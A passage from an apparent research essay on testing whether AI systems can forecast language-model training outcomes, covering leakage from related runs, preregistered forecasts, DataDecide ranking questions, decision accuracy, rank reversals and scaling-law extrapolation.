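Other runs from the test run's sweep are an especially large source of leakage. Huaqing Zhang, Kaiyue Wen and Tengyu Ma published NCPL in 2026, a language model trained on past runs to predict performance from numerical settings. Zhao and colleagues retrained it on their own collection and also gave it the beginning of each curve. Their skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecast's error to the error of repeating the last observed value, so 0 means no improvement over repeating that value and 1 means a perfect forecast. NCPL scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep, and 0.28 when the researchers removed them.

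An even simpler method finds the five past curves most like the beginning of the test curve and averages how they continued. It also benefited from sibling runs, scoring 0.85 with them, better than NCPL, and 0.57 without them. If the collection contains runs with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, a predictor can do well on a run at 0.002 by interpolating between them, without having learned what a learning rate does.

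The drop to 0.28 probably overstates the effect. When Zhao and colleagues removed everything from the test run's source, NCPL's skill was 0.46, even though it had less related material to learn from. The test runs fell into five groups, and in three of them the two versions of NCPL had trained on identical data and differed only through randomness in training. Averaging their errors in those three groups gives skills of 0.37 and 0.39. A fairer estimate is therefore that the apparent skill fell by about half, from 0.79 to a little under 0.4.

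Language models that haven't trained on the collection can also exploit runs from the test run's own sweep if the prompt includes them. Adding three related runs, retrieved by text search, to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 42% when the search excluded that sweep and by 81% when the search could return runs from it.

The examiner should still provide small sibling runs of the competing options, because a developer facing a scaling decision would have them. But the examiner should withhold siblings that ran at the target scale or finished after the developer had to decide, because they leak information the developer didn't have.

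### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to anonymize the runs. The examiner replaces "FineWeb-Edu" with "dataset 7" and removes run names, which in Marin's case can encode the optimizer, month, model width and learning rate. The system then needs a description of how the dataset was made, or it has nothing to reason about. A precise description of a famous dataset is easy to recognize, but a vague one leaves out information that a developer would have had. In a sweep that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, the best models needed the description of a code change to predict which run would win.

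Splitting the data by sweep and lineage keeps closely related runs from appearing on both sides of the split, but it discards a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues replaced every number in a run's name with a placeholder, so that runs differing only in learning rate, width, seed or date fell into one family, and they removed any family that contained a test run. They also kept a run on the same side of the split as any run it had resumed or branched off from, because the two share part of their curve. Removing the families eliminated 1,654 of 6,552 records. In one group it left only 2 of 71 training runs, so some of the lost skill there reflects a lack of data. Even after these steps, a broader search for family links and aliases connected 462 of the 918 runs in their basic training set to an evaluation run.

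The most direct way to prevent memorization is to use runs newer than the model. The model's release date is a safer cutoff than the stated end of its training data, which developers don't always document. Zhao and colleagues tested models on 129 runs from new owners, all created after the team had trained its own small forecaster. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both reached a skill of 0.74, compared with about 0.65 on the main set of loss curves. The new runs may have been easier, but there was no sign that skill disappeared on runs the models were unlikely to have seen. The next model may have read the answers to these questions, and replacing them makes it hard to tell whether the model improved or the questions got easier.

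An examiner who trains runs privately can choose exactly what varies between them and can reuse the results for as long as they stay secret, but the training takes a lot of compute. At the throughput assumed earlier for an H100, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 hours, so 20 options with three seeds each would take about 25,000 H100-hours. Those runs would give 190 pairs to compare, all at a single model size far below frontier scale. To keep the results secret, the examiner also can't publish which two-way questions a system got right, because that would reveal the answers.

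### Forecasts registered before a run starts

If a system answers before the run begins, no outcome can leak. Marin already registers its own forecast before each big run and then streams the run live, according to Dial, who led the design of the largest one. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that a registered forecast for the largest Delphi run came within 0.2% of the final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run.

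The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252. The run's actual loss was lower by less than 1%, or at most about 0.023, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). In the made-up example, configurations A and B end up 0.062 apart, so forecasts this accurate for both would be enough to pick the right one.

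These forecasts came from people using scaling laws. An examiner could give an AI system the same small runs, ask for its own forecast before launch, and later compare its error with that of the human forecast. Timing matters because a system with web access can copy Marin's forecast once it is published, and can extend the visible curve once the run is live.

Changes made during a run can also make its forecast hard to judge. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives a prediction, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. It describes the prediction as a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. The team updated the data mixture during the run, which finished on November 5. If such a run does better than predicted,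 the forecast may have been too pessimistic or the changes may have worked, and nobody can tell which. An examiner could reduce the ambiguity by also asking for forecasts of scores at points in training before any change.

Registered forecasts are also slow. Marin scheduled about 80 days to train the 535-billion-parameter model. That run yields one result and no comparison, because nobody trained a rejected design at that size. Sweeps of small runs would be a better target. If a project like Marin published the list of configurations before starting its next thousand small runs, AI systems could register predictions for all of them, and the examiner would have many decisions to score within weeks or months.

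### When memory counts as expertise

Human researchers also rely on what they have read, so a test should not penalize a system for doing the same. One question before the 535-billion-parameter run was whether to keep z-loss, a penalty that stops a model's raw output scores from growing too large. In earlier experiments, Marin had found that z-loss seemed harmless and could keep the scores from exploding late in training. A system that recommended keeping the penalty based on those findings would be doing what a good researcher does. Dial later reported that the loss blew up in long training runs without the penalty. A system that had read Dial's account would make the same recommendation, but it would only be repeating the outcome.

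A reasonable rule is to allow everything that was public when the developer had to decide and nothing that came later. The examiner can apply this rule to web search, at least roughly, by filtering pages by date. Applying it to a model's memory is much harder, since nobody can remove the later papers from a trained network. For older runs, the examiner can't be sure whether a correct answer came from information available at the time or from something published later.

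How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants help with a fairly ordinary dataset choice may not care whether good advice comes from recall or reasoning, as long as the next choice resembles past ones. Someone forecasting how far AI could automate research should care a lot, because new designs have no literature to recall. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish components that the public record covers well from untried designs, where a forecaster has to understand the mechanism.

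Examiners can score familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. They can also look for cases where the familiar answer is wrong, such as a dataset with an excellent reputation that loses at a particular size. A system that relies on reputation will get these cases wrong even when the names are shown. Each case needs several seeds and a clear margin, because a surprising result from a single run may be noise.

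## Ranking tasks: which configuration wins at the larger scale

DataDecide is the best public source for ranking questions about training data. Magnusson and colleagues built it to measure how often small experiments pick the right dataset. They used its training runs to compare prediction methods, but an examiner can use the same runs to test an AI system.

### The DataDecide suite

The suite contains 1,050 models: 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, each with 3 random seeds. A recipe is a text collection prepared in a particular way. Some recipes are well-known collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and others are variations on one collection. Dolma 1.7, for example, appears in its original form and in versions without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit posts, or without Flan, a set of instruction examples. Several versions of DCLM-Baseline keep only the documents that a quality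 classifier scores highest, using different classifiers and thresholds. Three recipes mix DCLM-Baseline with Dolma in different proportions.

The models range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size, the recipes share an architecture, batch size and learning rate, set by rules of thumb based on model size. Every configuration gets 100 tokens per parameter, about five times the compute-optimal ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Many developers train for this long because a smaller model takes less compute to run. At 1 billion parameters, all three seeds ran to completion. At smaller sizes, Magnusson and colleagues capped the second and third seeds at 25% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The whole suite took about 820,000 H100-hours.

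Each model's score is its average accuracy over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, except where results are given for a single benchmark. The ten include MMLU, the science exam ARC, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. A run with 150 million parameters therefore uses

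(6 × 150 million × 15 billion) / (6 × 1 billion × 100 billion) = 2.25%

of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The names of the sizes are rounded, and the exact parameter counts give 1.9%. But a developer needs a small run for every recipe, so comparing all 25 at 150 million parameters costs more than half of one target run.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to one target run | All 25 recipes, in target runs |
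|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.0025 |
| 150 million | 15 billion | 2.25% | 0.56 |
| 300 million | 30 billion | 9% | 2.25 |
| 530 million | 53 billion | 28% | 7 |
| 750 million | 75 billion | 56% | 14 |
| 1 billion (target) | 100 billion | 100% | 25 |

### Decision accuracy

Magnusson and colleagues score a prediction method by its decision accuracy, the share of pairs of configurations for which the predicted winner is the actual winner at the target scale. If P is the set of all pairs (A, B), y is a recipe's actual result at the target scale and ŷ is the predicted result, then

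decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)].

The sum runs over all pairs in P, and the bracket is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. The actual result is the mean over the three seeds at 1 billion parameters. Only the order of the predicted results matters, so the small model's score can serve as the prediction even though it is far too low. Random guessing scores 50% on average. When there are no ties, Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank agreement, equals twice the decision accuracy minus one.

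A made-up example with five recipes shows what the number does and doesn't capture.

| Recipe | Small-scale accuracy | Target-scale accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 58 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 38 | 57 |
| D | 37 | 52 |
| E | 35 | 54 |

Five recipes make ten pairs. Copying the small-scale ranking gets eight of them right, for a decision accuracy of 80%. It gets A against B and D against E wrong because they are rank reversals. A system can show judgment beyond copying only on these two pairs, since copying also gives the right answer on the other eight.

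The total score may not show whether a system can predict reversals. A system that predicts the order B, A, E, D, C gets both reversals right but wrongly places C below D and E, so it also scores eight out of ten.

Decision accuracy also weights every pair equally, although a developer usually trains only the top choice. The orders A, B, C, E, D and B, A, C, D, E each get nine pairs right, but a developer who follows the first would train A and score 2 points lower than with B, the best configuration and the top choice in the second order. An examiner should therefore also report regret, which is how much worse the chosen configuration did than the best one available.

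### How well small runs pick the winner

Ranking the recipes by their average accuracy on the ten benchmarks at 150 million parameters correctly predicts which recipe has the higher average at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs. This share, called decision accuracy, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. For the same compute, partly trained larger models predict the better recipe as well as fully trained smaller models do. Stopping a run early leaves its loss higher, but this affects all 25 recipes, so it presumably changes their order very little.

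Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws. The standard version fits a curve from compute to loss, using at least three model sizes, and then a second, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The predicted winner is the recipe with the highest extrapolated accuracy. None of the eight made better decisions than ranking recipes at a single size for the same compute. In principle they should have, because a fitted curve can show one recipe catching up with another, as Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) points out in its summary of the work.

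Large forecasting errors are one likely reason. Even when the standard version used every size below 1 billion parameters, it missed the target accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. In the five-recipe example, neighbouring recipes are only 1 to 3 points apart at the target scale, so independent errors of that size would often put them in the wrong order. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 65 points. Every run in DataDecide has the same number of tokens per parameter, so the two effects are hard to separate. These results show that curves fitted to a few small, noisy runs can be unreliable, but they don't rule out that a better method, or a well-informed AI system, could anticipate some of the reversals.

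How well small runs predict the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, they predict it with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the target runs do better than a trivial guess. On HellaSwag, the smallest runs are uninformative, but predictions improve steadily as size increases.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) explains much of this variation with the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is how widely the 25 small models' scores spread on a benchmark, and the noise is how much a model's score varies over its last five checkpoints. Across the benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise was informative alone. An examiner can compute the ratio before writing any questions and leave out benchmarks where the small models' results are almost useless for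 predicting the winner at the larger scale.

### Better measures for small models

Accuracy leaves out how much probability a model gives the correct answer. If a small model raises that probability from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, its accuracy on that question is still zero. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked the small models by the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, but still used accuracy at the target scale. With such continuous measures, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks using 0.01% of the target compute, about the amount in a 10-million-parameter run. On the programming benchmarks, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to predict anything.

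Once the small run used about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy tended to predict the winner better than the probability of the correct answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) similarly found that accuracy became much more informative as models grew beyond 2 billion parameters, mainly because it rose more steadily during training.

Later measures do even better at the smallest sizes. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* ranked the 25 recipes using models below 100 million parameters. It scored how well those models predicted a stronger model's written reasoning, giving more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also uses written solutions but needs only their text. It combines ten measures, such as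 whether the correct token is among the model's top predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. With models of 4 to 90 million parameters, its best measure matched the rankings given by accuracy, using about 10,000 times less compute.

This sets a higher standard for an AI system. If the examiner shows it one of these measures, it can appear very perceptive just by copying the resulting order. If the measures shown disagree, the system has to know which one to trust at a given size, which is part of the judgment a developer needs.

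### When small runs misrank data

An accuracy of 80% means that in about 60 of DataDecide's 300 pairs, the recipe that led at 150 million parameters lost at 1 billion. Some of these are close pairs that noise put in the wrong order. Magnusson and colleagues say these are hard to distinguish from true crossovers, though the trends they observed often cross.

Changing the learning rate can reverse a ranking even when scale stays the same. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* compared 125-million-parameter models trained on DCLM and on a version of it with more repeated text removed, using two similar learning rates and three seeds. DCLM had lower loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the other version did better on both at the higher rate.

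The researchers criticize DataDecide for using the same settings for every recipe, because developers tune the settings of a large run to its data. They define the best recipe as the one that wins after each is tuned separately, so they tuned the larger models for each of their 23 recipes. Using much lower learning rates in the small runs raised the rank correlation between the small runs and the tuned larger models from below 0.75 to more than 0.92. With ordinary learning rates in the small runs, keeping only the top few recipes could lead to a final loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's.

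They call ordinary small runs unreliable, while Magnusson and colleagues call the 80% a strong baseline, but the two results are close. If results are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to getting about 78% of pairs right, and 0.92 to about 88%. The two groups disagree about which recipe should count as the winner. A system could correctly predict which recipe would be best after tuning and still be marked wrong on a DataDecide pair, so the question has to state the settings of the target run.

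How strictly to filter data may also depend on scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. Keeping 3% was best at about 10²⁰ FLOP, but the estimated best share rose to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. The proposed explanation is that small models need more selective data, while larger ones can learn from noisier, more varied text. The shift was much more gradual when the researchers kept the model size fixed and only added tokens.

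*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and finds that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Its experiments cover cases where text is scarce relative to compute. There, a strict filter presumably also forces more repetition of the remaining text, which is the harm that Wang and Kanamori measured. The result may therefore not apply to a developer who has plenty of text.

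However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied the share of documents that a quality classifier kept, across several model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear trend with compute after accounting for noise. Others conclude that lighter filters catch up as compute grows, and the paper suggests this is because they rely on extrapolation. A system that always predicts that the lighter filter will catch up would thus be using a contested rule. DataDecide may also be too small to show many such reversals, since its largest runs use about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a scale at which strict filters might still be close to the best.

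For mixtures of sources, small runs look more reliable. *Olmix* (2026) trained pairs of small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how well they predicted text from the evaluation tasks. Small models with 30 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the large ones, which means they ranked roughly 86% of pairs correctly under the same assumption. That is much better than *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) would lead one to expect. It argues that small runs have limited ability to predict the outcome of data choices, because loss tracks ability only while the data stays the same and formulas for benchmark scores are unreliable. *Olmix* may have found better agreement partly because it measured a continuous quantity at both scales, which avoided the step from loss to accuracy.

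### What language models have been asked so far

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test in which a general language model ranks the recipes in DataDecide, or a similar suite, at the larger scale, though several projects come close.

In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used DataDecide's smaller runs to predict the results of its runs at 750 million and 1 billion parameters. Their predictor is TabPFN, a network that finds patterns in tables of numbers and doesn't read text. Its predictions of final loss were off by 0.018 on average, and the error rose to 0.112 when they removed the column that identified the recipe. They also ran NCPL, the language model trained on past runs, but its input has no field for the data recipe, so it makes the same prediction for all 25 recipes at a given size and can't rank them.

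TabPFN had small-scale results for every recipe, but its data identified each recipe only by a label. It therefore can't use the fact that one recipe is a strictly filtered version of another. That makes it a good baseline for a language model, which can read the recipe descriptions. If the language model does no better, either the descriptions added nothing useful or the model didn't interpret them correctly.

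In *AutoData* (2026), language-model agents wrote rules for selecting pretraining text and improved them over a few hundred trials with a small model. The resulting recipes beat human-designed ones and carried over to several larger sizes. However, the agents received a score after every trial and never had to predict which recipe would win at a size they hadn't tried. The agents that Meng and colleagues tested did extrapolate from small runs to larger ones, but they were scored on the accuracy of the numbers they predicted, and none of their tasks came from DataDecide.

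Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked models for the probability that one of two runs would end with the lower loss. They asked about each pair in both orders, averaged the answers, and dropped pairs whose final losses were nearly equal. On 36 pairs that differed by a described code change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the winner every time, while choosing whichever run was ahead early on was right 46% of the time. Both runs in a pair were the same size, so the result is little evidence about predicting winners at a larger scale. But it does show that models can use a description of a change to pick the winner when early results are misleading, which predicting a rank reversal also requires.

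### Turning DataDecide into a task for an AI system

The examiner first picks the cutoff between what the system sees and what it must predict. With a cutoff at 150 million parameters, the system could get the results at that size only, or at all ten sizes up to it. The ten runs together use about 3.5% of the target compute per recipe, compared with 2.25% for the largest alone, so a developer could feasibly run all ten. Their results also show whether the gap between two recipes is growing or shrinking as model size increases.

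For each recipe, the system should get a neutral name and a description of the data sources and filtering. It also needs the learning rates, the number of tokens, and the small models' scores on each benchmark, both as accuracy and as the probability of the correct answer. It is better to show each seed's scores separately than to average them, because a 1-point lead is much stronger evidence if it appears in all three seeds.

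The examiner hides every result above the cutoff, including the sizes between 300 and 750 million parameters. Early checkpoints of the larger runs must also be hidden. They predict the winner about as well as finished small runs with the same compute, and showing them would change the task to continuing a curve. An agent that can run code should get the permitted results as files and have no access to the public collection.

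A suitable question would be: "Recipes 7 and 12 will each train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with the settings above. What is the probability that recipe 7 has the higher accuracy, averaged over the ten benchmarks and three seeds?" It specifies the settings, the measure and the scale, all of which can change the winner. Asking again with the recipes swapped, as Zhao and colleagues did, cancels any preference for the option listed first.

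The alternative is to ask the system to rank all 25 recipes. This takes one answer instead of 300 and can't produce contradictions such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking is also better for measuring regret because it includes a first choice. However, it doesn't show which comparisons the system considers close.

Probabilities show how confident the system is in each pick, which matters to a developer. If the system gives A a 95% chance of beating B, the developer can go ahead with A. At 55%, it may be worth training both at 300 million parameters first, which would take 18% of the compute of a target run. Probabilities also reveal partial knowledge. Suppose a system gives A a 55% chance against B and C a 90% chance against D, and B beats A. The system picked the wrong winner in the first pair, but its lower confidence there reflects some knowledge of that pair.

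The examiner can then repeat the questions twice, once without the descriptions and once without the small-scale results. A system that does equally well without the descriptions is relying only on the small-scale results. If it does equally well without those results, it is relying on what it knows about such datasets, which could be expertise or a memory of the published results.

### Tests built around rank reversals

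Most pairs keep their order at the larger scale, so a system that copies the small-scale ranking scores well on the full set. Keeping only the reversed pairs would reduce the copier's score to zero, but it would give 100% to a system that always picks the small-scale loser without considering whether the small-scale result might be right. A system could also end up doing this by accident, for example if the prompt hints that small-scale results are often misleading.

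Adding an equal number of unreversed pairs brings both strategies down to 50%. But the choice of pairs matters, because reversals tend to happen between recipes that were close at small scale. In the five-recipe example, the gaps in the reversed pairs are 1 point (A and B) and 2 points (D and E). If the examiner adds A against E and B against E, with gaps of 6 and 5 points, then picking the small-scale loser whenever the gap is 2 points or less, and the winner otherwise, gets all four pairs right.

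The repair is to match each reversed pair with an unreversed pair that looked the same at small scale.

| Pair | Gap at small scale | Small-scale winner | Target-scale winner | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | A | B | Yes |
| C and D | 1 | C | C | No |
| D and E | 2 | D | E | Yes |
| B and C | 2 | B | B | No |

Any rule that uses only the gap treats A and B the same as C and D, so it gets one of the two pairs right. The same holds for the other two pairs, so every such rule scores two out of four. To do better, a system has to use other information, such as the descriptions, the results on individual benchmarks or the trend over several sizes.

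Besides matching pairs on the gap, the examiner should choose pairs that come from the same small size and have similar noise between seeds. The pairs should also have similar gaps at the target scale, because a pair that ends nearly level may have the wrong answer recorded. If the system sees several sizes, it seems better for most purposes to keep the trend visible and compare the system with a fitted scaling law. Matching on the trend too would keep extrapolation from helping, but noticing that a lead is shrinking is part of good judgment about scale, as the made-up example with two loss curves showed.

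Matching creates a problem because half of the matched pairs are reversals, compared with about a fifth of all pairs in DataDecide. A system that expects only a fifth of pairs to reverse will seldom predict a reversal, so it might score close to 50% even if it is fairly good at judging which pairs are more likely to reverse. The examiner could tell the system that half of the pairs are reversed, or compare its answers within each matched couple and give a point if it assigned a lower probability to the small-scale winner in the reversed pair. For example, suppose A beat B and C beat D at the small scale, but only the first result reversed at the larger scale. A system that gives A a 60% chance of winning and C an 85% chance gets the point. One that gives both the same chance, whether 80% or 20%, gets half a point.

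DataDecide has enough reversals for a modest test of this kind. If each of the roughly 60 reversals at the 150-million cutoff had a suitable match, there would be about 120 pairs, but some of the reversals will be due to noise. A lower cutoff would give more reversals, but they would presumably be noisier.

The matched score can't replace decision accuracy on the full set. Suppose a system spots half of the 60 reversals but also wrongly predicts a reversal in 20% of the 240 pairs that keep their order. On a matched test it gets 65% of pairs right, clearly above chance. On the full set it corrects 30 of the small ranking's errors but adds 48 new ones, so its decision accuracy is 74%, below the 80% a developer would get by copying the small ranking. To beat the small ranking on this set, a system that spots half of the reversals must wrongly predict a reversal in fewer than one in eight of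 the other pairs.

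## Forecasting the result of a larger run that is held out

A forecasting question can use a large run that has no rejected alternative, such as the largest OLMo or Delphi model. The examiner gives the system the finished smaller runs of a model family, withholds the largest one, and asks it to predict that run's final loss or benchmark accuracy. The system must also give a range to show how sure it is.

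### When a close forecast picks the wrong option

Suppose two data recipes reach 60% and 62% accuracy at the target scale. Forecasts of 50% and 55% would still lead a developer to choose the better recipe, but forecasts of 61.5% and 60.5% would lead to the worse one, even though they are much closer to the actual results. As with the loss forecasts in the first section, an error shared by both options doesn't affect the comparison.

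When two forecasts are compared, how much of their error cancels depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose two recipes truly differ by 2 points and each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, a developer who follows the forecasts will choose the better recipe only 64% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the developer will choose it 87% of the time. An examiner can't infer this correlation from forecasts of single runs, so where a suite has two options at the target scale, it is worth also asking for a forecast of the difference between them, with its own range.

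A developer can't tell from a ranking alone whether the better option is good enough to justify the cost of the run.

### Why the forecast needs a range

In the made-up example from the first section, configuration A had losses of 4.51, 3.58 and 3.00 at C = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A forecaster who sees only these three runs has to guess the loss floor. The table shows the results of three guesses, with the other two coefficients chosen to match the first and last runs.

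| Assumed floor | Fitted loss at C = 0.01 | at C = 0.1 | at C = 1 | Forecast at C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 4.51 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| 2.00 (true value) | 4.51 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 2.10 | 4.51 | 3.57 | 3.00 | 2.31 |

All three curves pass within 0.02 nats of every small run, yet their forecasts differ by up to 0.15 nats, more than twice the gap between configurations A and B at the target scale. If the small runs are noisy by about 0.02 nats, we can't tell from them which curve is right, and a sensible forecast range has to cover all three forecasts.

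In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this disagreement between fits as a source of uncertainty in addition to each fit's own margin of error. They look for competing fits by starting the fitting procedure from 64 different points. A system that reports only the margin of error around its best fit will usually give ranges that are too narrow.

Badly tuned small runs cause a different kind of error, because they shift the whole curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings at each size didn't produce a reliable law. With 64 settings the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune: at 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss,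 compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning of the small runs therefore presumably exaggerates how much scale helps and makes the forecast too optimistic.

### Forecasts that people have made

The best-known precedent is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no numerical error.

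OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. GPT-4 came close to the forecast in five groups and fell short in the easiest group. The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes many abilities that developers would like to forecast.

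Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, described a forecast in enough detail to serve as a reference for testing AI systems. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the results of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 3.2% of the compute used for the smaller target and 1.3% of that used for the larger. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

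Researchers can also forecast without training any models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Models from different families turn compute into ability at very different rates, so a single curve from compute to accuracy fits them badly. But three combined scores, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, explained about 97% of the variation across the benchmarks. Within a family, the main combined score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from the three scores.

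Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 stronger ones. Their forecasts had much lower errors than forecasts based on compute alone, even on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

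This precedent is a weaker guide to scaling decisions than it looks, because the method forecasts a model's performance on the harder task from its scores on standard benchmarks, and an untrained model has no scores. A developer would first have to forecast those scores from smaller models of the same family, a step that the published tests mostly leave out.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

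Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast accuracy directly from model size and tokens, but the average error was over 30 points. So their main method has two steps, like the standard version that Magnusson and colleagues tried on DataDecide.

The first step forecasts the task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes:

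L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The second step converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here b is the accuracy of a model that guesses, a + b is the maximum accuracy, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k, which is negative, sets how steep the curve is. The researchers had only 16 runs to fit the first formula. They could use about 1,400 checkpoints to fit the second, because checkpoints from different models tend to lie on the same curve.

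Errors in the two steps can add up. On the difficult version of the science exam ARC, the forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's task loss was off by 7.0%. The second step, which forecasts accuracy from loss, was off by 7.6% even when given the model's actual loss, and the two steps together were off by 16.9%. Errors can also cancel. On BoolQ, which the researchers left out of their main results because it was so noisy, the loss forecast was off by 11.4% but the final accuracy forecast by only 1.8%. An examiner should ask for the loss forecast as well as the accuracy forecast, since a good accuracy forecast may be luck.

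The second step tended to have larger errors on benchmarks where the loss of a 1-billion-parameter ladder model fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82). A system that gets these checkpoints can use them to decide in advance which benchmarks need wide ranges.

The effect of a loss error on the forecast accuracy also depends on how steep the curve is at that loss. For example, on a four-choice test with b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1.0 and k = −10, if the true loss is 0.90 and the forecast is 0.95, the forecast accuracy is 72% instead of 80%. At a true loss of 0.50, the same error of 0.05 changes the accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

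At a loss of 1.50, a model would score 25.5%. On a test with 500 questions, luck moves a guessing model's score by about 2 points, so the test could not distinguish this model from one that guesses. If all the small models are in this region, their accuracies contain almost no information about where the curve turns upwards. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks accuracy starts to improve only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

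van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured how badly this can go on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP get at most 2% of them right, while the largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, gets 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP was 13 points too low. Adding the models up to 10²² FLOP hardly helped, and the forecast was still 12 points too low.

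Their remedy is to make the test easier by adjustable amounts. They showed the models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that could see the solution influence each next token. More help raised accuracy smoothly, much as more compute does, so even the small models produced useful scores. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, ℓ + (A − ℓ) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

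C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. F is the score of models too weak to show any progress, and ℓ and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test. The forecast for the largest Delphi model was off by less than 3 points when it used the same models up to 10²⁰ FLOP and the stronger model's help.

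The method needs several seeds. With only the original seed at each budget, the average error over nine sets of training models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs written solutions and new measurements on the small models, which a system that has only recorded scores lacks. An alternative is to fit the second step on stronger models from outside the family, as Held did for Delphi, though those models may follow a different curve.

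In other cases there may be no stable curve to find. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmarks from an earlier set of training runs and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy or showed no trend. The paper counted a benchmark as predictable if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden S-shaped jump fails this test, but the second step above can describe one if some of the small models have already begun to improve. The 39% may therefore understate how many benchmarks the two-step method can predict.

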